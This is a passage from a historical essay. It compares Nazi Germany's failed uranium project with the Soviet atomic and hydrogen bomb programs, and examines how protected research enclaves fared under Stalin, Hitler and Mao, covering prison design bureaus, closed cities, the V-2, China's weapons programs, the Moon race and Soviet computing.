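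Popp and colleagues reply that Germany never began a bomb program, so none could have failed. They note that German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by leading members of the uranium project. Heisenberg wrote about elementary particles and edited a book on cosmic rays, from which Soviet scientists concluded that Germany was not working on a bomb.

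The project also left materials unused. In the spring of 1940 Harteck borrowed 15 tons of dry ice to use as a moderator and asked for all the uranium available. Diebner and Heisenberg sent him 185 kilograms. Popp and de Klerk cite a recent calculation that about 12 to 20 tons of uranium oxide would have produced a self-sustaining reaction. Germany may not have had enough uranium then, but it later took 370 tons of uranium oxide from Belgium, and none of it went to the project.

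Both sides accept that Germany never had anything like the Manhattan Project, but Walker's claim that the scientists did all they could is hard to reconcile with the missing work on bomb physics. That work needed no scarce materials, and two men in Birmingham had done it in a few days. Walker writes that no one in Britain or America fully understood bomb physics in the summer of 1942 either. In his review of the book, *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2025), Reed answers that British and American reports had already covered critical mass, explosive power and premature detonation. Reed is a party to the dispute because he co-authored the 2026 paper, but the reports he lists are real, and the Uranium Club produced nothing like them.

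It is much less clear why the scientists didn't do this work. In *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, Gottstein (2016) believes that Heisenberg was relieved to find a bomb impracticable, because it spared him a choice between building one for Hitler and risking his life by refusing. Popp and de Klerk went further in 2023, arguing that Heisenberg and even the army had deliberately held back. In the 2026 paper, they and Reed conclude only that "We will never know." This is the safer view, because reluctance, fear, other interests and an honest belief that the job was too big would all have left the same gaps in the files.

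### How much was due to fanaticism

Doctrine about physics mattered least of the causes that came directly from Nazi beliefs. The army commissioned and used the theoretical work it needed, and no official is known to have blocked a calculation or an experiment because it relied on Einstein's ideas. However, the campaign against modern theory had deprived Germany of some good teaching, and Popp and de Klerk count the regime's lack of interest in "Jewish" science as part of the explanation.

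Emigration did more harm. The Nazis' hatred of Jews drove out physicists who could have written the memorandum Germany lacked, and two of them, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote it for Britain instead. The physicists who stayed had fewer strong critics around them. Heisenberg believed that a reactor would stabilize its own temperature, a mistake that could have killed the experimenters if a reactor had ever worked, and nobody corrected him before the war ended. Still, Germany had kept physicists able to do what Frisch and Peierls did. The refugees at Los Alamos, who knew their former colleagues well, thought they were in a close race with them.

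Fear of the regime discouraged ambition. Nazi party members and others in the Uranium Club did not trust one another, and members did not want to risk their safe, comfortable jobs. Abraham Esau, who ran the project for part of the war, warned scientists that talking up a bomb might put them behind barbed wire for two years, and that they might be "lost" if they had nothing to show at the end. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask for 120,000 men. German physicists had no quota to meet and were safer promising little, whereas fear drove officials in the Great Leap Forward to promise impossible harvests. Any harsh dictatorship might produce this caution, but Nazi violence made it more sensible.

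The project's administration was fragmented more because of how the Nazis governed than because of what they believed. Heisenberg and Diebner ran competing experiments, and the authorities divided the heavy water among three groups. Karl Wirtz, who worked with Heisenberg, later thought that the combined supplies would have been enough for a working reactor. But rivalry among Nazi leaders had also helped save Heisenberg from Stark's allies. Secrecy within the project is also weak evidence of fanaticism, since the Manhattan Project was highly secretive.

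Early victory explains the timing better than any of these factors. The only moment when a plutonium program might have succeeded came just as Germany seemed to have won. Karl Becker, the scientifically trained general who had brought the Uranium Club under the army, had killed himself that April after accusations over ammunition shortages, and his successor, Emil Leeb, cared little about research. Nazi overconfidence may have contributed, but a government with no ideology could easily have decided it didn't need an expensive weapon that was several years away.

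Even if everything else had gone well, limited industrial capacity would probably have kept Germany from building a bomb during the war. Britain is the best comparison. It had the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, refugee scientists and freedom to criticize, but its program merged with the American one, and it built no bomb of its own during the war. A tolerant Germany with the same factories, under the same air raids, might have had a working reactor and a much better theory of the bomb by 1945, but very likely not the bomb itself.

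## How the Soviet Union built a bomb under Stalin

In 1941, before Germany invaded in June, the Soviet physicists Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich made the calculation that the Uranium Club never did, estimating that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. They started from a published paper by Peierls that also lay behind the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, according to the historian David Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Their figure was too low, as Frisch and Peierls's had been, but they had recognized that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons.

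The Soviet Union built its bomb soon after the worst of Stalin's terror. In 1937 and 1938 the secret police wrecked the physics institute in Kharkov and shot Lev Shubnikov, who ran its low-temperature laboratory. In Leningrad they shot Matvei Bronstein, one of the country's best young theorists. In 1940 they handed Fritz Houtermans, a refugee from Nazi Germany, back to the Gestapo. They also arrested Alexander Leipunski, a former director of the Kharkov institute, but released him. According to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000), the same police force hired Leipunski in 1946 to help it talk to nuclear scientists.

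Soviet physics could absorb these losses because it had grown so much since the revolution. Khariton, Zeldovich and the bomb project's future leader, Igor Kurchatov, had all worked at the physicist Abram Ioffe's institute in Leningrad or at its offshoots, and all three survived.

### From Flerov's letter to the first test

The German invasion stopped nearly all Soviet nuclear research. In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the air force, wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. Flerov concluded that other countries were secretly working on a bomb.

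Soviet intelligence already had much better evidence. In October 1941 John Cairncross, a British official spying for Moscow, had passed on the British committee report that impressed the Americans. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that the British were feeding him false information. Stalin ordered a study of the uranium bomb only on September 28, 1942, after receiving separate intelligence about German research. Flerov's letter may have helped, but Holloway gives more weight to the intelligence.

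Kurchatov took charge and read the British report that autumn. He told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Even so, in early 1945 his Moscow laboratory had fewer than 100 staff and seven tons of uranium oxide, and its experimenters borrowed electrical meters from one another for a day or two at a time. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for only about 400 more people.

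Two weeks after Hiroshima, on August 20, 1945, Stalin signed a decree setting up a Special Committee under Beria and a new directorate to build the plants. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. Kurchatov's first reactor sustained a chain reaction on December 25, 1946. A much larger reactor in the Urals, built to make plutonium, started up in June 1948. On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan.

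### How much time each kind of help saved

In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes count four Soviet spies at Los Alamos. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team. He told the Soviets about implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates, and gave them a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions. Holloway thinks stolen secrets saved the Soviet project months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's summary of his book (1995). The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years, while a Russian article on the website Libmonster puts the saving at a year at most.

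In *Why spy?*, the historian Wellerstein (2015) doubts that anyone can calculate how much time spying saved, because Soviet scientists repeated the work themselves. He adds that most of the labor of building a bomb goes into making uranium-235 or plutonium, and Soviet engineers had to work out most of that process on their own. A finished design could not be built without plutonium, and the Urals reactor did not produce enough for one bomb until about mid-1949.

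In September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb of its own design, lighter than its first bomb and nearly twice as powerful. The stolen American design therefore probably saved no more than two years. It may have saved less, because the designers had given copying it priority over their own design.

**Knowing that a bomb was possible.** After the war, many American scientists argued that the only real secret was that a bomb would work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought industrial know-how mattered more. Soviet physicists learned little from Hiroshima about whether a bomb was possible, because they had been reading British and American reports for three years. It had a much greater effect on Stalin. The request for 400 people in May 1945 shows how small the project might have remained if nobody had used a bomb. Germany's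 leaders, who had no such demonstration, never funded a full program.

In 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough uranium. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany in the uniforms of secret police colonels and learned that a company had hidden a large stock in a town called Neustadt. About ten towns in the Soviet zone had that name. In the last one they visited, they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels at a tannery.

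Altogether, Soviet teams took about 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany. The first reactor held about 50 tons of uranium and the Urals reactor 150, so the German supply could have filled both. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the German uranium had saved a year. This is believable, because the Soviet plant that made reactor fuel began processing imported ore only in 1947. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, but Soviet prospectors soon found large deposits in eastern Germany.

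**German specialists.** The chemist Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the German nuclear project, made it for the Soviet Union at a factory near Moscow. A CIA report released through the National Security Archive ranks uranium production as the Germans' most important contribution and a porous barrier for gaseous diffusion as the second. Gaseous diffusion enriches uranium by pumping uranium gas through thousands of such barriers, which uranium-235 crosses slightly faster than uranium-238. The barrier did not contribute to the 1949 bomb, which used plutonium.

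Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, quotes the CIA's overall verdict that the Germans "greatly accelerated" Soviet nuclear research. The agency relied entirely on the accounts of returning Germans, who had some reason to exaggerate. Oleynikov, a Russian weapons physicist, thinks that German resources of all kinds saved up to five years. This is probably too high, because it seems to be based on an American forecast that the Soviet Union would need ten years, and American intelligence knew very little about the project.

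Kurchatov wrote in 1946 that the German uranium had substantially changed the situation. *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that Russia's state nuclear company published documents on the Germans' role that year. Some Russian accounts still exaggerate the project's independence. In *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project*, Chernyshev (2025) writes that the country succeeded "without any assistance".

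**Prison labor.** Beria could assign the project as many prisoners as he wanted from the millions in Soviet labor camps (Kozhevnikov 1991, *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*). The police directorate that supervised Kurchatov's laboratory had grown out of the administration of mining camps. Forced labor let a poor state build quickly in remote places where few people would have gone willingly. It was not technically necessary, since the United States built its bomb plants with paid workers.

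The state took similar risks with employees who were not prisoners. German scientists who handled radioactive waste in the Urals said that safety precautions "were most noticeable by their absence". In September 1957 a waste tank exploded at the plutonium complex that had sent them the waste.

By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb project, according to official figures that Holloway cites. About half were looking for uranium or mining it, including 200,000 in Eastern Europe. Stalin was willing to impose almost any sacrifice to get the bomb. The country had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, and the project expanded through the famine that followed. Britain, a democracy, had better information, since it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and employed Fuchs himself after the war. But it spent far less and did not test a bomb until October 1952, three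 years after the Soviet Union.

These savings overlap because the spies mainly saved time on design, the German uranium saved time on reactors, and different teams did the two jobs in parallel. Without either, the first test would probably have come in about 1951 or 1952. It might have come much later if Stalin had not made the bomb a priority.

### What Soviet scientists copied and what they invented

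The first Soviet reactor and bomb were almost exact copies of American ones, according to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*. Soviet designers had better ideas for the bomb by 1949, but Stalin's government chose to copy the American one because it wanted a weapon that it knew would explode. The Urals reactor differed more from its model, with fuel channels that ran vertically rather than horizontally as in the American plutonium reactors.

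Copying the Americans could also mislead Soviet researchers. Before the war, they had favored enriching uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier uranium-238 moves outward. After Kurchatov read the intelligence reports in 1942, the researchers shifted toward gaseous diffusion because the Americans were using it. The first Soviet diffusion plant opened in 1948 with 6,200 machines. Moisture reacted with the uranium gas and left powder inside them. Even after repairs, the plant could enrich uranium to only 75%, not the intended 90%. Meanwhile, a small group under Max Steenbeck, a captured German physicist, developed a light, cheap centrifuge. Soviet engineers improved it, and centrifuges eventually replaced diffusion.

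The hydrogen bomb is a better test of whether Soviet weapons designers could do more than copy. It gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and needs a fission bomb to start the reaction. Fuchs had passed on an early American design by Edward Teller, which was supposed to ignite one end of a long container of heavy hydrogen and let the reaction spread. The design did not work. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes how Soviet scientists kept working on their version, which they called the "tube", until early 1954, long after the Americans had given it up.

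The young physicist Andrei Sakharov proposed a different design, a "layer cake" of fusion fuel and uranium wrapped around a fission bomb. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1953, and it exploded with a force of about 400 kilotons, nearly twenty times that of the 1949 bomb. Teller had thought of a similar arrangement, but the weapons designer German Goncharov found that Sakharov's was an original Soviet design.

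The layer cake was hard to make much more powerful. In early 1954 Sakharov and his colleagues came up with what he called the "Third Idea", which uses the radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate package of fusion fuel. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had reached the same solution in 1951. The Soviet Union tested its version on November 22, 1955, at 1.6 megatons. The United States had first tested a two-stage device on November 1, 1952, so the lag had fallen from four years to three. The Soviet Union also dropped its device from an aircraft, which the United States did not do with a two-stage weapon until 1956.

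Fuchs had mentioned compression by radiation, so Soviet physicists had a starting point. But in the 1940s nobody in either country knew how to use the idea, and Goncharov found no sign that Soviet designers learned anything useful from the American test of 1952. His evidence comes largely from a presidential archive that foreign historians cannot enter, and he spent his career at the Soviet weapons laboratory. Still, the long and fruitless work on the "tube" supports his account, since scientists with a stolen solution would have had no reason to continue it. The Soviet Union could clearly solve a very hard problem without a blueprint, but it had not shown that it could do so first, and by 1954 its designers knew that the Americans had succeeded.

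### How Beria ran the project

Beria distrusted both spies and scientists, so he checked each against the other. Soviet physicists repeated measurements the spies reported, and most did not know that their results were being checked against foreign data. The project also gave similar tasks to separate groups and compared the results. In 1946 fifteen organizations submitted designs for a diffusion barrier. The winning barrier let too much gas through unseparated, and two German groups later produced better ones.

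Kurchatov pursued graphite and heavy-water reactors, plutonium and enriched uranium, and several methods of enrichment at the same time, much as the Manhattan Project had. This was expensive, but it meant that a single mistaken decision could not stop the whole project.

Beria offered scientists large rewards. After the 1949 test, Riehl became a Hero of Socialist Labor, the state's highest civilian honor, and received a first-class Stalin Prize. But failure was dangerous. In November 1946 inspectors found almost a hundred times too much boron in the uranium for the first reactors, and investigators suspected everyone's materials. Riehl eventually remembered that his old company had stored uranium oxide in a shed that had once held boric acid. Secret police officers, eager to collect every scrap of the oxide, had swept the floor and picked up boric acid with it.

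Steenbeck learned on March 1, 1948, that his centrifuge work would end unless he separated uranium by April 1. His group succeeded on March 21. The threat worked because Beria had set a physical test that nobody could pass by lying, whereas officials could satisfy Mao with a false harvest report. Nuclear weapons suited Beria's methods unusually well because it is easy to tell whether a reactor sustains a chain reaction.

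Officials remained rivals despite his power. When a police directorate took over a project to make heavy water, the minister of the chemical industry refused to let it build on his ministry's sites. The police put the plant in the Arctic mining town of Norilsk and supplied it with ammonia from a local coke works. Impurities made the liquid foam, and the plant never ran reliably. The government closed it in 1962.

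### Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria

Kapitsa, whom Stalin had kept in the country since 1934, was the only scientist besides Kurchatov on the original Special Committee. On October 3, 1945, he wrote to Stalin that Beria should learn more respect for scientists. In a second letter, on November 25, he compared Beria to an orchestra conductor, who "should not only wave the baton, but also understand the score". He wanted the project to choose one cheap and original route to a bomb and to require a scientist's signature on administrators' orders. He asked Stalin to release him if this was impossible.

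Stalin released Kapitsa in December. The following spring a government commission approved his latest machine for producing oxygen, with minor criticisms. The government then added three engineers who opposed him to the commission, and the enlarged commission reached a much harsher verdict. In August 1946 Kapitsa lost his oxygen department and his institute. He spent years experimenting at his country house and got the institute back only in 1955.

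Kozhevnikov finds that Kapitsa probably wanted a larger role in building the bomb and threatened to resign as a bargaining tactic. Popular accounts instead say that he refused to build a bomb for Stalin. The circumstances suggest that Beria arranged Kapitsa's fall, but no document proves it.

Kapitsa survived telling Stalin that Beria was incompetent, as few other Soviet citizens could have. But he could not change how the project worked, and losing him did not noticeably delay it. He was probably wrong about the bomb, since copying and duplication got quick results. The greater damage was to his work on oxygen production, the subject he knew best. The commission had condemned his process as inferior to German methods, but industry in the Soviet Union and abroad later used it widely. Beria's management got good results on a project he needed to succeed, but it gave little protection to a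 useful scientist who had lost political favor.

### The physics conference that never met

In March 1949, five months before the first test, Soviet physicists were preparing for a conference that could have done to them what the 1948 session had done to geneticists. Lysenko's victory had encouraged physicists at Moscow University, who resented the more powerful physicists of the Academy of Sciences. They accused their rivals of "idealism", Lenin's term for doubting that physics describes an objective world, and of "cosmopolitanism", a charge aimed mainly at Jews. An organizing committee met forty-one times, rehearsed the speeches and reserved a hall for 600 people. The conference was due to open on March 21, but the party leadership postponed it, and it never took place.

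The best-known explanation is that Kurchatov told Beria, and perhaps Stalin, that the conference would damage the bomb project. In one version, Kurchatov warns that giving up relativity and quantum mechanics would mean giving up the bomb, and Stalin tells Beria to leave the physicists in peace, because they can always shoot them later. Vizgin (1999) argues more broadly, in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, that physicists in the 1940s and 1950s used their importance to the bomb as a shield against ideological attacks, and that this saved physics from the fate of biology.

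The main critic of this view is Alexei Kojevnikov, the same historian who wrote about Kapitsa under another spelling of his name. In 1991 he thought that Kurchatov had "probably" stopped the conference. After studying party archives, he concluded in *President of Stalin's Academy* that no document supports the story. The party's Secretariat made the decision on April 9, and he found no evidence that Beria or Stalin took part. Kurchatov had not yet produced a bomb, so he was not in a strong position to object. Even in private, officials could not argue that correct philosophy might harm correct physics.

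Kojevnikov credits a bureaucratic maneuver by Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president. The education minister had proposed May 10 as a new date, but this time Vavilov did not sign the proposal. The party's propaganda chief then sent the Secretariat a note recommending a delay without naming a date. The Secretariat approved his wording, apparently without much thought, while Vavilov seems to have been in the room on other business. With no date set, the officials responsible dropped the matter.

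The Kurchatov anecdote is weak evidence because it comes from physicists' recollections and flatters them. The lack of documents does not disprove it, since Beria could have made an unrecorded telephone call. But Kojevnikov's account of Vavilov's part is also largely circumstantial, and *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union* (Pechenkin, 2025) still finds no documented reason for the cancellation. The archives are much clearer about who made the formal decision than about why.

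Vizgin's broader claim does not depend on the anecdote. Kojevnikov himself reports that the organizing committee's critics avoided criticizing people working on the bomb, as one would expect if the project protected them. He also found that nobody on the committee accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism. The draft resolution would have humiliated leading academicians and moved money and influence to the universities, but not banned any theory. The bomb may have saved some careers in 1949, but modern physics was probably in less danger than genetics had been.

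Other fields escaped a takeover like Lysenko's without a nuclear project to protect them. In 1950 Stalin rejected the anti-Western theories that had dominated Soviet linguistics and backed conventional scholarship. Pechenkin found that ideological campaigns in chemistry, as in physics, rewarded conformity and narrowed research but did not destroy much of it. The successful bomb test also did not protect every physicist. Ioffe, who had trained Kurchatov and drafted the order that began the Soviet project, lost the directorship of his institute in late 1950, while the party was removing Jews from senior posts.

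## Protected enclaves: rockets, closed cities and computing

The bomb project was the largest of many protected enclaves in the Soviet Union. The secret police had run laboratories staffed by prisoners since the early 1930s, and after the war the government built whole towns for weapons scientists. *The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2020) puts the military share of Soviet research spending at about two-thirds, and many Soviet physicists and engineers therefore worked under special rules.

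### How an enclave works

An enclave needs a patron who can overrule anyone competing for the same people and materials. The patron suspends any rules that obstruct the work. Occasionally these include a scientific doctrine, as when Soviet physicists sheltered geneticists in the 1950s. Rocket engineering contradicted no official theory, so the patrons of missile programs mostly suspended rules about people, such as tests of class background. They also supplied food, housing and equipment that the rest of the country lacked. But they maintained secrecy and surveillance, because the most privileged scientists also knew the most secrets.

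Most patrons cannot judge the science themselves, so they rely on results a layman can see, such as whether a missile flies, and sometimes give two teams the same problem. Protection lasts only while the patron holds power and still wants the result.

| Enclave | Patron | What the patron relaxed | What stayed | How protection ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet prison design bureaus | Secret police | Hard labor and hunger | Imprisonment, secrecy | Release of successful prisoners; closure in 1953 |
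| Soviet closed cities | Party leaders and weapons ministries | Shortages, poor housing | Checkpoints, vetting, secrecy | Funding collapsed after 1991 |
| German V-2 program | The army, later also Albert Speer | Limits on money and materials | Gestapo surveillance | The SS took control in 1944 |
| Chinese bomb, missile and satellite programs | Zhou Enlai and Marshal Nie Rongzhen | Class suspicion, political meetings, food shortages | Political campaigns, in weaker form | Rebels attacked Nie and many scientists after 1966 |

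### Prison design bureaus

Russians called a prison laboratory a *sharashka*. Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki* explains that the Bolsheviks distrusted engineers educated before the revolution but needed their experience, so they accused these engineers of sabotage and made them work as prisoners. This explanation makes the system sound more deliberate than it was by the late 1930s, when the police arrested many people without considering whether the state needed them.

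Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, was one of them. The police arrested him on June 27, 1938, tortured him and sent him to a gold mine in the far northeast, where he nearly died. He survived because Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer and a fellow prisoner, asked for him at his prison bureau in Moscow. NASA (2013) suggests that the engine designer Valentin Glushko, arrested three months before Korolev, escaped the camps by denouncing him, though the sequence of events is unclear. The two men worked together for years although they loathed each other.

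Tupolev and his fellow prisoners designed the Tu-2, one of the best Soviet bombers of the war. The government freed Tupolev in 1941 and Korolev in 1944. Tupolev had designed successful aircraft for years before his arrest, so the prison design bureaus restored some of the expertise lost to the terror rather than making the engineers better. The two leaders of Korolev's rocket institute could not return to work because the police had shot them in January 1938. Ten years later, the first long-range missile that Korolev built for the Soviet army was a copy of the German V-2.

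Imprisoned aircraft designers had a strong reason to do good work, because success could free them and nobody could fake a test flight. Doctors who did research in the labor camps faced no such test. *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* describes how they had to please camp administrators, and so kept silent in their work about the starvation and forced labor around them. In 1949, according to Wikipedia, the police extended the prison bureaus to many kinds of civilian research. The system lost its patron, Lavrenty Beria, when Stalin's successors arrested him in 1953.

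### Closed cities

Schweiger and colleagues count 95 Soviet "science cities" in what is now Russia, towns that the government built or enlarged around a research center. Most date from after the Second World War. Those that worked on nuclear weapons, missiles, aircraft and electronics were usually closed cities. Outsiders needed a permit to visit, new residents needed clearance from the secret police, and foreigners were barred. Residents had to conceal where they lived. In return they got better apartments, fuller shops and more concerts and plays than other Soviet citizens.

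The Soviet government built a weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, in the Urals, to duplicate the one at Sarov, the closed city where Yuli Khariton's group had designed the first Soviet bomb. If an enemy destroyed one laboratory, the other could go on working. The government also wanted the two to compete. Competition was useful because almost the only people qualified to criticize one laboratory's secret warhead designs worked at the other.

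Secrecy made the planning of these cities worse, because officials often chose to risk a bad decision rather than consult experts and risk a leak. The economic historian Mark Harrison told Schweiger and colleagues that he imagined them picking sites like a blindfolded child pinning the tail on a donkey. A remote forest town is a poor place to attract customers, but this hardly mattered for a weapons laboratory, whose only customer was the state.

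### The V-2

The German army began funding rocket research in 1932, before Hitler took power. In 1937 it opened a large secret center at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. Schweiger and colleagues call it the first science city. Wernher von Braun's engineers there first flew the V-2 successfully in October 1942. Rockets did not conflict with Nazi doctrine, so the army mainly had to defend the program against rival claims on steel, labor and skilled men.

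After British bombers hit Peenemünde in August 1943, the German government moved rocket production into tunnels near Nordhausen. Prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp dug the tunnels and assembled the rockets. About 60,000 people passed through Dora and its subcamps, and roughly 20,000 of them died. The rockets killed about 5,000 people, mostly in London and Antwerp.

Germany fired some 3,000 V-2s, each with a one-ton warhead. Together those warheads weighed less than the bombs the British dropped on Dortmund on March 12, 1945. The rocket could hit a city but not reliably anything smaller, and Germany had no nuclear warhead to make that accuracy sufficient. The army's rocket was a technical triumph, but it was a very poor weapon for a program that imposed about the same economic burden as the Manhattan Project.

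A test flight shows whether a rocket works, but not whether the money would be better spent on fighters. Vannevar Bush's complaint about dictatorships applies here, because no independent body could tell Hitler that the V-2 was a bad bargain. The program's protection was also incomplete. In March 1944 the Gestapo jailed von Braun for about two weeks, partly for saying that he cared more about spaceflight than weapons. The army and Speer got him out, but the SS, which had wanted the program, took it over that summer.

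### China's weapons scientists under Mao

An American mistake helped China start its missile program. Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, had advised the US Army's air forces with the rank of colonel. The United States detained him as a suspected Communist and let him leave in 1955. Within a year or so, he was running China's new missile academy.

His main patrons were Zhou, the premier, and Nie, who ran defense research. *China's space development history* (Erickson, 2014) describes their support. Nie reclassified space scientists as "workers", which protected them from the charge of being bourgeois. During the famine after 1958, the navy and several military regions sent food to the academy for its technical staff only. In 1961 Nie drafted the Fourteen Points, a policy that reserved five days of the six-day week for research and limited political meetings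 and manual labor.

Nie also treated failure differently from most officials. The government had purged Peng Dehuai for reporting bad news about grain, but when China's first missile of its own design crashed in March 1962, Nie told the staff that failure was a necessary part of development. The engineers traced the crash to flaws in the overall design, improved their ground tests and flew the missile successfully in June 1964. All eight test flights of 1964 and 1965 succeeded.

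The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and the educated class, began in 1966. In Beijing, rebels attacked 131 of the 170 senior scientists in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Altogether, 106 of the Academy's scientists died as a result of persecution, according to Wang (2010), *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*. Zhou and Nie moved the Academy's weapons institutes under military control, but this did not stop the violence. In June 1968 a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, a British-trained metallurgist who directed research on rocket materials. Zhou ordered armed guards for several hundred scientists and engineers only after Yao's death.

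People farther from Beijing had less protection. Wikipedia's *Two Bombs, One Satellite* reports that by September 1971 the persecution had reached more than 4,000 staff at the nuclear weapons center in Qinghai, in the remote northwest. More than 40 killed themselves and five were executed. Nie himself had to write self-criticisms, partly for trusting experts too much.

China's weapons program still made progress. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, 32 months later. The United States had taken more than seven years to get from one to the other, though it did not know beforehand that a hydrogen bomb would work. China launched its first satellite in April 1970. Before the launch, several hundred thousand militiamen guarded the telephone lines that would carry its data.

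The delays were longer for projects that had barely started by 1966. China approved an intercontinental missile in 1965 but did not fly one over its full range until 1980. According to an official history, the first satellite could have flown by the end of 1968. But official historians writing after Mao's death had good reason to blame the radicals for everything. One official history blames a rocket failure in July 1979 partly on the Gang of Four, Mao's closest radical allies, who by then had been under arrest for almost three years.

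The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* credits the nuclear program's success partly to institutions that protected it from Mao. This is only partly right, because Mao also approved the program, defended its budget during the famine and endorsed some of the protection. Erickson's comparison with military aviation is more informative, because aircraft designers also worked under Mao but had weaker patrons, and the Cultural Revolution devastated their industry. Although the nuclear enclave did not keep Chinese weapons scientists safe, it kept enough of them at work to sustain the program.

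### From Sputnik to the lost Moon race

The Soviet space program is the best evidence that a repressive state can reach the frontier first. Korolev's R-7, the first intercontinental missile, flew successfully in August 1957. It put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on October 4, and another version carried Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, on April 12, 1961. The United States launched its own satellite about four months after Sputnik and put an astronaut into orbit ten months after Gagarin.

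Part of this lead was an accident. Soviet designers expected their hydrogen bomb to be very heavy, so they built a large rocket to carry it, and that rocket made an excellent space launcher. American warheads were lighter and needed smaller rockets. The US Army could probably have launched a small satellite in 1956, but the Eisenhower administration had given the job to a less advanced Navy project. Still, copying cannot explain Korolev's success, because nobody had shown him how to do this.

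The Soviet government kept Korolev's name secret and called him only the "Chief Designer". *Soviet rocket man was known in West* (Siddiqi, 2008) shows that several Western analysts had worked out who he was and that major publications had printed his name. The secrecy therefore did more to deny him credit at home than to hide him from the Americans.

The Soviet Union lost its lead during the race to land people on the Moon, mainly because its government started late and spent too little. President Kennedy committed the United States in May 1961. According to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*, Korolev won Nikita Khrushchev's interest in June 1963, then lost it by saying that a landing would cost the equivalent of $40 billion. Khrushchev promised a full program in March 1964 but had not delivered by May. The formal decision came that August, more than three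 years after Kennedy's. Cappiello writes that the high cost of Soviet research more generally made it a target for budget cuts in the early 1960s.

Meanwhile the designers were fighting one another. Glushko wanted the Moon rocket, the N1, to burn toxic propellants that engineers could store at ordinary temperatures. Korolev insisted on kerosene and liquid oxygen, so Glushko refused to build the engines. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who mostly made aircraft engines and could only offer small rocket engines. The N1 needed 30 in its first stage, while the American Saturn V needed five. A third designer, Vladimir Chelomei, who employed Khrushchev's son, won a separate project to fly people around the Moon.

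Korolev died during surgery in January 1966, and his successor, Vasily Mishin, had much less influence. To save time and money, the program never built a stand for test-firing the whole first stage. All four N1 launches failed between February 1969 and November 1972. The second destroyed its launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon.

None of this depended on Marxist doctrine. The Americans had also suffered from rivalry between their armed services, but solved it for the Moon program by giving one agency control. The Soviet Union, despite its planned economy, left three design bureaus to compete for the same money. It could afford two competing bomb laboratories but not competing Moon programs.

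Repression did harm the people involved. The arrests of 1938 had helped turn Korolev and Glushko into enemies, and by some accounts a jaw broken under interrogation made it harder for surgeons to get a breathing tube into Korolev in 1966. But even if Korolev had lived and Glushko had cooperated, the Soviet Union would probably have lost the race to the Moon, because it started three years late and had less money.

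### Why an enclave was not enough for computing

Soviet computing began well. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had a small electronic computer working by 1951, and his next machine, the BESM in Moscow, was one of the fastest in Europe. Nuclear weapons designers and missile engineers needed computers for their calculations, so the government supported the work.

At the same time, Soviet philosophers and journalists were attacking cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had named in 1948. A philosophical dictionary of 1954 called it a reactionary pseudoscience. The campaign was short. The dictionary's 1955 reprint dropped the entry, and that year mathematicians who worked on military problems published a defense of cybernetics. A Russian translation of Wiener's book appeared in 1958, and the party program endorsed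 the subject in 1961. The attacks probably discouraged some students and some civilian uses of computers, but they did not stop Lebedev from building the machines.

His best machine, the BESM-6, went into production in 1968 and could perform about a million operations a second. Malinovsky, in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, reports that Soviet scientists used it to finish processing data from the joint Apollo-Soyuz flight of 1975 half an hour before the Americans. One job is a poor test of a computer, and Malinovsky was a Soviet computer designer himself, but the BESM-6 was clearly a capable machine. The larger problem was that the country built only 355 of them in about twenty years, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Soviet Computer Industry*.

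Factories and ministries needed thousands of cheaper machines that could share programs. Soviet computers mostly could not, because different organizations had designed them separately. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that all ran the same software. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum describes the System/360 as proof to Soviet engineers that such a family was possible.

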